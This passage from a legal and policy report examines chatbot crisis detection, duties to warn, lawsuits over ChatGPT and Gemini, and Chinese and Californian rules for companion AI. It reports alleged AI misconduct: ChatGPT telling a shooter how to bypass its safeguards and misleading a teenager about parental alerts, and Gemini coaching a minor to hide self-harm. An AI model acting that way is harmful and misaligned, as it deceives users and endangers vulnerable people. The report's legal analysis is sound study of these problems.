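| False alerts | 1.2 million | 12 million |
| Share of alerts that are right | 59% | 12% |
| People at risk whom the classifier misses | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Full-time reviewers needed | About 6,000 | About 28,500 |

A drop of less than one percentage point in specificity multiplies the false alerts by ten, because almost no one the classifier checks is at risk. OpenAI gives the example of a rare disease, for which even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. A "correct" alert means only that the user showed signs of suicidal planning, and most such people will not die by suicide. The 0.15% is also an estimate from software that makes mistakes.

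A second automated check can reduce the reviewers' workload. Suppose a slower, more careful model rereads every alert in the last column, keeps 90% of the correct ones and rejects 95% of the false ones. Reviewers would then receive about 2.1 million alerts, 72% of them correct, and 4,500 people could handle them. But the system would now miss 260,000 people at risk instead of 90,000. The real improvement would also be smaller than these figures suggest, because both models may well make the same mistakes, such as misreading a song lyric.

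OpenAI says a small team reviews cases for Trusted Contact. A hundred reviewers working at this pace could read 48,000 cases a week, less than 2% of the alerts in the better column. OpenAI can manage with so few reviewers because most adults probably have not named a contact, and perhaps because it reserves human review for much stronger signs than the ones it counted in October 2025.

### What reasonable care can demand

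Learned Hand's formula, B < P × L, helps to show how much review a court might expect. If a reviewer costs $40 an hour and takes about five minutes to read an alert, B, the burden of reading it, is about $3.30. L, the loss, can be the value that US transport officials have placed on preventing a death, a little over $13 million. Reading the alert is then worth its cost if P, the chance that it prevents a death, is greater than about one in four million.

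Reviewing all 2.9 million alerts in the better column would cost nearly $10 million a week in wages, or about $500 million a year. Preventing three deaths every four weeks would justify that cost. If ChatGPT's users die by suicide at roughly the world's average rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, about 2,000 of them die this way each week, so reviewers would have to prevent only a tiny fraction of those deaths. Even with 99% specificity, they would have to prevent three or four a week.

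By this calculation, a high rate of false alarms does little to justify having no human review. But P is the chance that review prevents a death, which is much smaller than the chance that the user is in danger. A reviewer who has nobody to notify and no way to speak to the user cannot prevent a death. For most adults, the more useful precaution may be to give the reviewer a way to intervene, such as offering a live conversation with a crisis counsellor.

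Besides paying wages, a company has to find and train thousands of people and look after staff who read about suicide all day. Strangers would also read the private messages of more than a million wrongly flagged people every week. A court would probably count this intrusion as part of the burden too, but nobody has a price for it, and Hand's formula doesn't include a way to weigh it.

The formula works best when applied to each intervention separately. A weak sign justifies showing a crisis line. Notifying a relative can embarrass or endanger someone, so it requires stronger evidence and human judgment. Sending police to a person's home requires the most of both. OpenAI's procedure broadly follows this order, but a claimant would want to know where the company set each threshold and what its data showed about the cases just below it.

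A claimant could argue that someone should review just the accounts with the most frequent or most serious flags, which would cost far less than 6,000 reviewers. This would cover a case like that of Jonathan Gavalas, if Google's systems did flag his account 38 times. Legislatures can settle some of these questions in advance, as California's companion chatbot law does by requiring a crisis protocol.

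### The duty to warn other people

A ChatGPT user may also be a danger to someone else. The law does not usually require people to control others or to warn possible victims. The best-known exception comes from California. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could readily identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, and they held him briefly before releasing him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her two months later.

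In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that the relationship between therapist and patient can create a duty to a third person. If a therapist concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the potential victim, calling the police or taking other steps.

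California later narrowed the rule. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), its Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn when it released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood and then killed one. A statute now limits therapists' liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. The rules vary in other states, and some allow therapists to give a warning but don't require it.

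People confide in chatbots much as they do in therapists, and a provider may be the only one who knows about a threat. But a therapist has met the patient, is trained to judge danger and sees a few dozen people, while a provider must pick out a few attackers among more than a billion users. If one user in a million were planning an attack in a given week, the better classifier in the table would find 1,140 of the 1,200 planners but wrongly flag 1.2 million other people, so only about one alert in a thousand would be right. A duty to report every alert would overwhelm the police, so any workable duty would have to begin after human review.

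OpenAI is contesting such a duty in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and wounded six. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued the company in May 2026. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, on his choice of place, time and weapon, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denies wrongdoing. It told a federal court in Florida that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

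OpenAI has a good argument against a duty to warn if no human there read the conversations before the shooting. Joshi may not need to defeat that argument, because she says ChatGPT contributed to the attack, and the Florida rule that Judge Conway applied in *Garcia* covers anyone who creates a foreseeable risk of harm to others. Under that rule, OpenAI's duty would be to stop its product from helping a gunman, whether or not it also had to call the police. Joshi has also had to answer a free speech defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

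A stalking case is closer to *Tarasoff* because OpenAI allegedly had both a warning about a user and the names of people he might hurt. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a California woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous but warned none of the people he had named in his chats. She says the company had once deactivated his account after flagging it for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons".

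### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had flagged and closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier over conversations about gun violence, but did not tell the police. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

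Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that the victims allege OpenAI's investigators had judged the threat credible and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that public relations played any part and said the executive blamed in the complaints was not involved. Sam Altman has apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia is also suing and alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected a staff recommendation, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

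OpenAI first argued that the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits belong in British Columbia because courts there are best placed to judge the province's policing, mental health care and gun rules (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It has also asked the federal court in California to dismiss them, arguing that it had no duty to tell the police. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) that a less heavily redacted version of that motion became public on 7 December 2026, weeks after OpenAI filed it.

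According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI argues that it does not have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. It also says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and that the plaintiffs quote her conversations selectively. The magazine Mother Jones has reported that ChatGPT also told her how to get around its safeguards.

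The comparison with a therapist helps OpenAI because *Thompson* suggests that California law would not require a warning unless the user had named a school or a person as a target. The eight months between the ban and the shooting also make it harder to argue that the danger was imminent in June 2025. Imminence is the standard OpenAI now applies before it goes to the police.

The plaintiffs have a better argument about knowledge. In the Florida State case, OpenAI can say that it didn't know, but here people at the company read the conversations and discussed whether to call the police. The 1,800 refusals may also hurt OpenAI, because if many came from the second account, counting them could have brought that account to a reviewer's attention. Closing the first account ended OpenAI's monitoring of the user but left her free to return on an account it wasn't watching.

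The plaintiffs would still have to show that a report would have changed something, which would require evidence of what the police already knew about her and what they could lawfully have done. A court might also worry that if a company owes a duty only when its staff have read a threat, it can avoid the duty by reading less. *Tarasoff* dealt with this by applying the duty even when a therapist should have concluded that a patient was dangerous but didn't. But there the court could look to the standards of an established profession, and companies that review chats have no agreed standard yet.

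### The privacy objection

Many users object to the monitoring. Al-Sibai reported for Futurism that users were furious when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that staff might read conversations and pass some to the police. A September 2026 class action challenges the human review.

Monitoring can also make people less safe. Some of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed valued chatbots because nobody was there to judge them. If such users learn that an employee may read their messages, they may say less or switch to an unmonitored service. The classifier would then look more accurate even though fewer people in danger received help.

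The safety argument is that ChatGPT already processes every message to answer it, so an automated scan for danger adds little intrusion as long as its result only changes the reply. The intrusion becomes serious when a person reads the conversation, and its extent depends on how accurate the scan is. With 99% specificity, seven of every eight people whose messages the reviewers read would have shown no sign of suicidal planning. A more accurate scan therefore protects privacy as well as lives, and a company that publishes its error rates lets users judge whether the added safety justifies the loss of privacy.

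Consent resolves part of the conflict. An adult who names a trusted contact has agreed in advance to that person being notified, and the contact sees no transcript. But people in crisis may never have named a contact, or may have nobody to name. China's rules for human-like AI services require emergency contacts in some cases.

Parental alerts are harder to justify by consent and are sometimes dangerous. One of the institute's fictional teenagers lived with an abusive father and told ChatGPT that he would kill her if it contacted him. The institute counts the lack of an alert as a failure, but a careful reviewer might have hesitated to send one to that parent. The right response would be to contact a different adult or a child protection service, which requires more than a standard message to whoever linked the account.

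ChatGPT conversations can also become public after someone has died. OpenAI asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations sealed, citing Canadian privacy law, the police investigation and an American law on stored communications. Corley refused on 3 December, allowing only narrow redactions, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy.

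A provider owes users the truth about whatever it monitors. The institute recorded ChatGPT telling a 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact their parents, even though the account had parental alerts turned on. A teenager who believed this might confide something they would otherwise have kept private, then find that their parents had received an alert about it. They would be unlikely to confide in ChatGPT again.

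## China's rules for human-like AI services

Companies that run companion chatbots in China have had a legal duty to alert a user's friend or parent in some emergencies since 15 July 2026, whereas OpenAI decides for itself when to do so. The Chinese duty took effect that day under the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published the Measures on 10 April with four other government bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security. The Measures are administrative rules, not an act of the legislature, but they work like a statutory duty.

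Chinese policy discussions often cite the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, according to Singer and Sheehan's *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (2026). Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in China, over 20% said they wanted to talk only to AI.

### Which systems the rules cover

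The Measures apply to services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and communication style and offer the public in China ongoing emotional interaction. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation of all 32 articles by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, shows that customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research are exempt only if they involve no ongoing emotional interaction, so calling a companion a work assistant doesn't exempt it.

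Whether the Measures apply depends mainly on the word "ongoing". *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, concludes that the rules cover long-term companionship but not a one-off customer service chat. Adapting to a user's emotions therefore doesn't by itself bring a system under the Measures. Suppose an airline's telephone assistant hears that a caller is upset, softens its voice and talks her out of a refund she is owed. The Measures ban emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions, but only in human-like services. A single call is probably not such a service, so she would have to rely on consumer law.

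General assistants are harder to classify, because people who first use them for spreadsheets may end up confiding in them. Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, told the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily that a work tool would break the rules if it quietly added "emotional memory" and gradually became a companion (冯, 2026, *拟人化互动服务之变*). The Measures don't specify how many days or messages make an interaction ongoing. They also don't define "emotional", which people understand differently, as the Peking University law professor Xue Jun points out in an interview (宋 and 温, 2026, *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长” 专家详解大厂“急刹车”后还有哪些难题*).

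Singer and Sheehan describe a definition of emotional interaction that the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed while the rules were still a draft. A conversation would count if it met two of three conditions: the system is actively recognising emotion, the result affects its output, and the system shows a "structured empathetic style". Any system that adapts to a user's emotions would meet the first two. Even conversations with the airline's assistant would therefore count, and only the word "ongoing" would keep it outside the rules.

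Hong's test could also discourage good engineering. A company that builds a separate emotion classifier, with labels an engineer can audit, plainly meets the first condition. A company whose model picks up emotion implicitly, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 does, could argue that it has no emotion recognition to switch on. A technical standard could settle such questions, and a national standards committee had already asked for proposals by February. When the Measures took effect, an official at China's electronics standards institute said supporting standards still needed work, according to *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026).

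It is also unclear who has to comply. The final text dropped the draft's definition of a provider. A start-up that builds a companion on another company's model can't tell from the Measures which of them must detect a crisis. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) calls for separate duties for direct and indirect providers. Foreign companies that operate from abroad are probably exempt, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

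### The duties, from launch to a crisis

Before launching a human-like service, the provider must assess the service's safety and send a report to the provincial office of the internet regulator. It must do this again when it adds related features, when new technology changes the service significantly, and when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check the assessment before they list the app.

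The assessment report must cover how the provider recognises and handles users in extreme distress, how it deals with complaints, how old users are and how long they use the service. The list doesn't expressly include a test of whether the chatbot makes people dependent or flatters them. A change like OpenAI's April 2025 update might not trigger a new assessment, since OpenAI considered it a modest improvement.

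A provider may not make it a "service goal" to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. This is difficult to enforce against a company that trains its chatbot on engagement, because such a company can cause dependence without intending to. Another article is more useful because it applies whatever the company intended. It bans excessive catering to users that induces dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. But an official would still have to show the damage, and in experiments so far the average effects on people's social lives have been small.

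At registration, the provider must ask for the user's age and a guardian or emergency contact. It must make clear that the user is talking to an AI, and repeat this in a pop-up or similar notice if the user shows signs of excessive dependence. It must also remind every user of the time after each two hours of continuous use. In the British trial, attachment grew from sessions of ten minutes or less, which would not trigger this reminder.

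Yao Rong, an education professor at East China Normal University, describes the reminders and time limits as part of a platform's continuing duty of care as risks build up. In 人民日报海外版's *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026), Yao adds that pop-ups alone don't show that a platform has met this duty. It also matters whether the platform's design draws people into constant use and whether it acts effectively when it finds a risk. A court applying negligence law would consider much the same factors.

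When a provider discovers that a user is experiencing extreme emotion, its chatbot must promptly produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help. The encouragement to seek help is important because a chatbot that only calms people could soothe a fear that protects them, as Gemini allegedly did with Jonathan Gavalas.

If a user is clearly about to attempt suicide or is in similar danger, the provider must intervene, for example by offering help, and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. It must do the same if a user is suffering a major financial loss. A companion app may therefore have to call a user's daughter if he is sending his savings to a fraudster.

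Users can ask to leave by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, and the provider must then stop promptly. It can't prolong the conversation to keep them there, with lines such as "Before you go, I want to say one more thing". The Measures don't make clear what should happen when a goodbye sounds suicidal, because the exit rule requires the chatbot to stop while the crisis rule requires the provider to step in. The sensible reading is that saving a life comes first, but a provider could reasonably want written confirmation of this.

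Users can copy or delete their conversations afterwards. Providers need separate consent to train models on conversation data that counts as sensitive personal information. Ordinary flirtation or a thumbs-up may not count, so providers can probably still train on much of the data that makes chatbots too agreeable.

Minors get the strictest protection. Providers may not offer them virtual partners or relatives, even with their parents' permission, and need a guardian's consent to offer children under 14 any other human-like service. They must also provide a mode for minors that lets guardians receive safety alerts, see a summary of use, block characters and limit spending. The ban names partners and relatives, so an AI "best friend" for a 15-year-old may still be legal, although the general rule against inducing dependence would apply to it.

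### How the final text differs from the draft

The CAC (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) published a draft on 27 December and took comments for about a month. The final text is stricter than the draft in some ways and looser in others.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Ongoing emotional interaction, with listed exemptions |
| User threatens suicide | A human takes over the conversation and the provider alerts a contact | The provider intervenes and alerts a contact |
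| Emergency contacts | For minors and older people | For all users |
| Minors | Emotional companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives |
| Older people | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and safety warnings |
| Training | Consent needed for all conversation data | Consent needed for sensitive data |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The regulators do not appear to have explained why they dropped the human takeover. Singer and Sheehan, writing before the final text came out, called the takeover "logistically complicated". They also cite the scholar Jeremy Daum, who warned that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make matters worse. A provider could reduce this risk by asking first, for example by offering to connect the user to a counsellor.

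OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning gives a rough idea of what the takeover would have cost. At that rate, an app with 100,000 weekly users would have 150 such people a week, and four full-time counsellors could spend an hour with each. A service with 100 million weekly users would need 3,750 counsellors, before counting any false alarms. Many small companies could therefore have afforded the takeover. It would have been a serious expense for the largest companies, though they also have the most money. The takeover might have survived if the rule had started with services above a certain size or let companies share a crisis centre.

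Without the draft's human takeover, the Measures rely heavily on the emergency contact. Requiring every user to name one fills a gap in OpenAI's system, where naming a contact is optional. But unlike OpenAI's procedure, the Measures don't require human review or a warning to the user before the service notifies the contact. A fully automated system could phone a user's mother by mistake or alert an abusive husband. Under the draft, a counsellor could have asked the user who was safe to call.

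### Emotion monitoring as a legal duty

The draft told providers to assess each user's emotions and level of dependence. The final text no longer says this directly, but in practice it still requires Chinese companion apps to monitor their users' emotions. It tells providers what to do when they "discover" extreme emotion or signs of addiction. They can't avoid looking for these signs, because they must also identify users' safety risks in time and be able to warn of excessive dependence. Their safety reports must cover how they recognise extreme situations.

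The law requires more than the technology can reliably do. In Debaupte and colleagues' test, voice systems missed most of the frightened speakers. Users' words are a better guide to their emotions than their voices, and the duty to call a contact applies only when the danger is clear. But nobody has set a numerical standard for when a user's mood requires a human to step in, or for when a chatbot is inducing addiction. Without one, cautious companies will interrupt many people who are fine, and it will be easier for careless companies to claim that they saw nothing extreme. Zhang Linghan considers the missing threshold the hardest part of putting the rules into practice.

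Monitoring also creates a new kind of sensitive record. To decide when to warn users about dependence, a provider has to estimate how attached each user is. The same estimate could show which users would pay most to keep their companion. The Measures require providers to protect privacy while they look for risks, but don't explain how. They do require encryption and forbid providers from giving conversation data to third parties without the user's clear consent or a legal basis. They also give users a right to delete their chats, but it is uncertain whether that right covers the provider's conclusions about their emotions.

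Age checks add to the intrusion. Reporters who tried the companion apps EVE and MoMood found that adults now had to enter their name, national identity number and emergency contact's phone number. The company then holds a person's legal identity alongside their most private conversations. The final text reduces the danger by dropping the draft's requirement that providers report users with major safety risks to the authorities. The police can still investigate, and providers must cooperate with official inspections.

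### Political content in the same rules

The article that bans encouraging suicide also bans content that harms the nation's honour, opposes the socialist system or promotes "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of history that challenge its own. Training data must conform to "socialist core values". Chatbots in China were already censored under similar restrictions on generative AI, and the Measures extended this censorship to services meant for confiding things people would not tell anyone else.

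The political rules can defeat the aim of protecting users. Someone grieving for a relative killed in the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown needs a listener who can talk about it, and a Chinese chatbot probably has to change the subject. Users who know about these rules also have reason to hide what is troubling them, which makes distress harder to detect. Because one set of rules covers both political content and user safety, a company with limited staff may prioritize whichever failure worries officials more.

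The other rules can work without the political restrictions, so another country could copy the rules on exits, emergency contacts or virtual partners for minors and leave the restrictions out.

### Small fines and large powers

If no other law sets a penalty, officials can issue a warning, order the provider to fix the problem and make it stop registering new users. If the provider refuses, or the violation is serious, they can shut the service down and fine the provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, about $1,500 to $15,000. If a violation harms someone's life or health, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, about $15,000 to $30,000. Fines this small would, on their own, give a company almost no reason to pay for a crisis team.

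The main threat to a provider is an order to close or removal from app stores, either of which can destroy a companion business. Other laws can also bring much larger fines, with China's personal information law allowing up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue. The weakness of the rules is that they have few penalties between a trivial fine and a shutdown. Providers know that a regulator may hesitate to close a service with millions of attached users over one badly handled crisis.

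The Measures also do not give injured users a right to sue under them. A bereaved family would have to sue under China's general civil law, though it might use a breach of the Measures as evidence of fault. Singer and Sheehan expect enforcement to come mainly from officials rather than lawsuits, so fewer internal documents are likely to become public than in the American cases.

### What has happened since July

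The largest companies withdrew their custom AI characters, known in China as agents, before the rules applied. Tencent's Yuanbao closed its characters on 30 June. ByteDance's Doubao, the country's most popular chatbot, and Alibaba's Qwen announced that they would close theirs on 15 July. Professor Xue attributes this mainly to the cost of compliance and uncertainty about the rules. Zhang Linghan explains that users had created too many characters for the platforms to check each one.

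The experts quoted in 科技日报's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026) link the closures to long-term memory and role settings. The British trial found almost no effect of memory on attachment over a month, which gives some reason to doubt that memory is the problem. The general chatbots also remain available, and people can still tell them about a breakup. *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026) reports that Doubao's notice directed users to a separate companion app. ByteDance thus keeps a companion business in an app where it can apply the identity checks and crisis procedures without imposing them on everyone who uses Doubao.

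Smaller apps responded unevenly. Southern Metropolis Daily had tested several in the spring and found sexual content, as well as modes for minors that anyone could skip with one tap. Local officials had one of them, EchoMe, removed from app stores, and it was still missing on 21 July. MoMood suspended its service in May. By mid-July it required minors to give a guardian's details and offered them only English practice and help with their emotions. Another app, 喵呜小手机, added identity checks but still had sexualised characters after the rules took effect, including one described as a 16-year-old girl. Most AI toys for children did not yet comply either, as 界面's *给AI玩具拟人化互动划红线，业内期待在实践中强化可行性* (2026) reported that week.

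On 20 July the CAC announced a campaign whose targets include AI characters that produce suggestive or vulgar content. The commentator Tian Feng says 14,000 agents were removed in Shanghai. Press reports from July and August describe removals, suspensions and new age checks, but no fines and no case about a missed suicide warning or a chatbot that made someone dependent. Officials and journalists can find a sexualised character by opening the app, but they can't easily see how a companion treats one user over six months. Xue calls these private one-to-one conversations especially difficult to supervise.

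The closures themselves have distressed some users. One woman, Li Linlin, cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend, according to the Associated Press' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). The Measures require a provider to tell users before it ends a service, but set no minimum notice period. Doubao gave 12 days' notice, three fewer than OpenAI gave for GPT-4o, and kept the characters' data available until 15 October. The Measures do not specifically require a company to check on its most attached users after it removes their companions, although it may have a record of who they are.

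## California's companion chatbot law and American proposals for a statutory duty

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, gives injured users the right to sue, unlike China's Measures. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and most of its duties began on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. The family of a 13-year-old girl is relying on the law in a lawsuit against Google.

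### What SB 243 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" in natural language and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across several interactions.

The definition excludes bots used only for customer service, business operations, productivity, internal research or technical help. It also excludes video game characters that can talk only about the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health. Finally, it excludes stand-alone smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor produce output likely to elicit an emotional response.

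An operator is anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to "a user in the state". If a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human, the operator must say clearly that it is artificial. The operator may not let the chatbot talk to users without a protocol to stop it producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the details.

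When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made, and describe their protocols. The office will publish the data. The number of referrals is a weak measure of safety because it leaves out everyone the system missed. According to the California Legislature's analysis of an earlier version, the bill once required independent audits and a count of how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. That count would have been more useful because it measures the chatbot's own behavior.

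Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation of SB 243 can sue for a court order, legal fees and damages. The damages are the actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Complying with the law doesn't protect a company from other claims, because the statute leaves all other legal duties in place. The statute has no rule on emotional dependence, or on chatbots that try to keep users from ending a conversation.

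### Whether a general assistant is a companion

People disagreed from the start about which chatbots the law would cover. CalMatters (2025) named ChatGPT as an example, while the legislature's analysis contrasted general-use models such as ChatGPT and Gemini with products marketed as companions, such as Replika. The final definition depends on what a system can do and doesn't mention marketing. The law firm Crowell & Moring calls it broad in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*.

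A general assistant that remembers its users and softens its tone when they are sad probably meets California's definition of a companion chatbot, because its replies are adaptive and human-like and its memory lets it sustain a relationship. The productivity exclusion is unlikely to exempt it, because that exclusion covers only bots used only for productivity, and many people confide in ChatGPT. The answer is less clear for an assistant without memory. A court would have to decide whether the ability to sustain a relationship is required or is just one example of how a system might meet social needs.

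Adapting to a user's emotions isn't part of the test, so an airline's telephone assistant that responds to a caller's anger is still excluded as customer service. Adaptation could matter a lot for smart speakers, though. A speaker that sets timers in a flat voice is excluded, but its maker could lose the exclusion by giving it a voice that comforts people.

### Emma v. Google

The parents of a seventh-grader from Charlotte, North Carolina, whom the complaint calls "Emma", sued Google and Alphabet in a California state court on 2 November 2026. Their lawyers announced the suit on 4 November, and the case moved to federal court the same day, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

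According to the complaint summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), Emma had no history of mental illness when she began using AI Mode heavily in December 2025. AI Mode is a conversational feature of Google Search that runs on Gemini. By March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. The family alleges that Gemini convinced her she had major psychological disorders, coached her to hide her self-harm and helped her plan her funeral.

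On 17 March the school's monitoring software flagged a document titled "Funeral". The alert went to a counsellor who had left the school nine months earlier, according to the EdTech Law Center, which represents the family. The counsellor warned Emma's parents, and her father intervened in time.

Google told AFP that it was reviewing the claims and took them very seriously. It also says AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to bypass them (The New Indian Express, *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer*, 2026).

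To win under SB 243, the family first has to show that AI Mode is a companion chatbot. Google can say that it is a search tool for finding and analysing information. The family can point to how Emma used it, including when she asked it, "how do i stop my addiction of asking ai random questions". That suggests compulsive use, but someone can compulsively ask questions without having a relationship with whatever answers them. Google's records should show whether AI Mode remembered her earlier conversations, which would be better evidence.

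Emma's home in North Carolina may be a bigger obstacle. Google could argue that a law about users "in the state" doesn't protect her. The family could answer that the phrase only identifies which companies have duties, that Google is one of them because Californians use AI Mode, and that any injured "person" can sue. California courts presume that the state's laws don't govern events elsewhere, but Google has its headquarters in California and may have made the relevant decisions there. Both readings are plausible, and a judge could dismiss the claim on this point without considering what Gemini wrote.

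The next dispute would be over the crisis protocol. SB 243 requires an operator to "maintain" one but doesn't set a success rate, so Google can argue that a protocol that sometimes fails still counts as one. The family's lawyer, Andrew Liddell, told AFP that Emma "was able to keep going back over and over and over again". If Gemini gave her information about ending her life, as the family alleges, it produced the content that the protocol is supposed to prevent. The transcripts should show whether it also referred her to a crisis service. According to Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026), which reprints passages from the *New York Times*, she allegedly told Gemini, "I am planning my own funeral", which would be hard to dismiss as an obscure hint.

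The complaint also alleges that Google's products never issued an alert "of any kind". That probably does not violate SB 243, because the law requires referring the user to crisis services but does not require a message to parents or schools. China's rules would have required the provider to contact a guardian once the danger was clear.

Google will find it hard to deny knowing that Emma was a minor, since she used a school account on a school-issued laptop. If the law covers AI Mode, Google therefore owed her the AI disclosure and the break reminders. The family says her sessions ran late into the night, but a reminder was due only if a session lasted three hours. Emma knew she was talking to an AI, so a missing disclosure would violate the law but have little connection to her injury.

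Emma's injury should satisfy the statute more easily than it would satisfy negligence law, under which courts often refuse to compensate distress alone. She needed an emergency psychiatric evaluation and now has weekly therapy. SB 243 doesn't specify how to count violations. If an inadequate protocol is one violation, the minimum award is $1,000. If every reply that should have included a crisis referral counts separately, the minimum for 500 such replies is $500,000. Her chats in December 2025 don't count either way, because the law had not yet taken effect.

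Focal News' *Bay Area Mother Sues Google and PolyBuzz Developer* (2026) reports on a December lawsuit over PolyBuzz, one of the companion apps in the farewell study. Nadeze Connelly alleges that the app gave her 9-year-old daughter access to sexually explicit role-play without verifying her age. The family lives in California, and a role-play app is much easier to call a companion than a search engine is. But the rules on sexual content apply only when the operator knows that the user is a minor, and a company that never checked the user's age can say it didn't know.

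### Adam's Law

California strengthened its rules within a year with SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. The state Senate passed it 39 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026), and Newsom signed it on 10 September, nearly six months after Emma's parents found her note.

For users under 18, the law requires risk assessments, independent audits, parental controls and crisis protocols, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). By default, chatbots must limit children to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, though parents can change these limits. A company that applies them mechanically could cut off a child who has just mentioned suicide, so the crisis protocol should take priority over the time limits.

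Adam's Law also requires measures to stop chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support. This requirement is the part of the law most relevant to affect adaptation, and it addresses a danger that SB 243 did not. Auditors will need a way to measure such encouragement. Kirk and colleagues have scored 100 models on relationship-seeking behavior, and an auditor could run a similar test on the version a company offers to children.

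Newsom signed another law the same day that sets a more open-ended standard. A social media platform with more than $100 million in annual revenue can be liable if it fails to use "ordinary care" and injures a child. The child can recover the greater of three times the actual loss or $5,000 per violation, with the per-violation amount capped at $1 million. California therefore has a general statutory duty of care for large social media companies, but regulates chatbots mainly through a list of required steps.

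### New York and Illinois

Two other states passed relevant laws in 2025, with quite different triggers.

| State | Trigger | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 243) | A chatbot capable of meeting social needs | Crisis protocol, AI disclosure, break reminders for known minors | Injured people can sue |
| New York | A system designed to simulate a lasting relationship | Crisis protocol, regular reminders that the user isn't talking to a human | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
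| Illinois | Therapy, including therapy offered by an AI service | Only licensed professionals may provide it, and they may not let AI detect clients' emotions | State regulator, up to $10,000 per violation |

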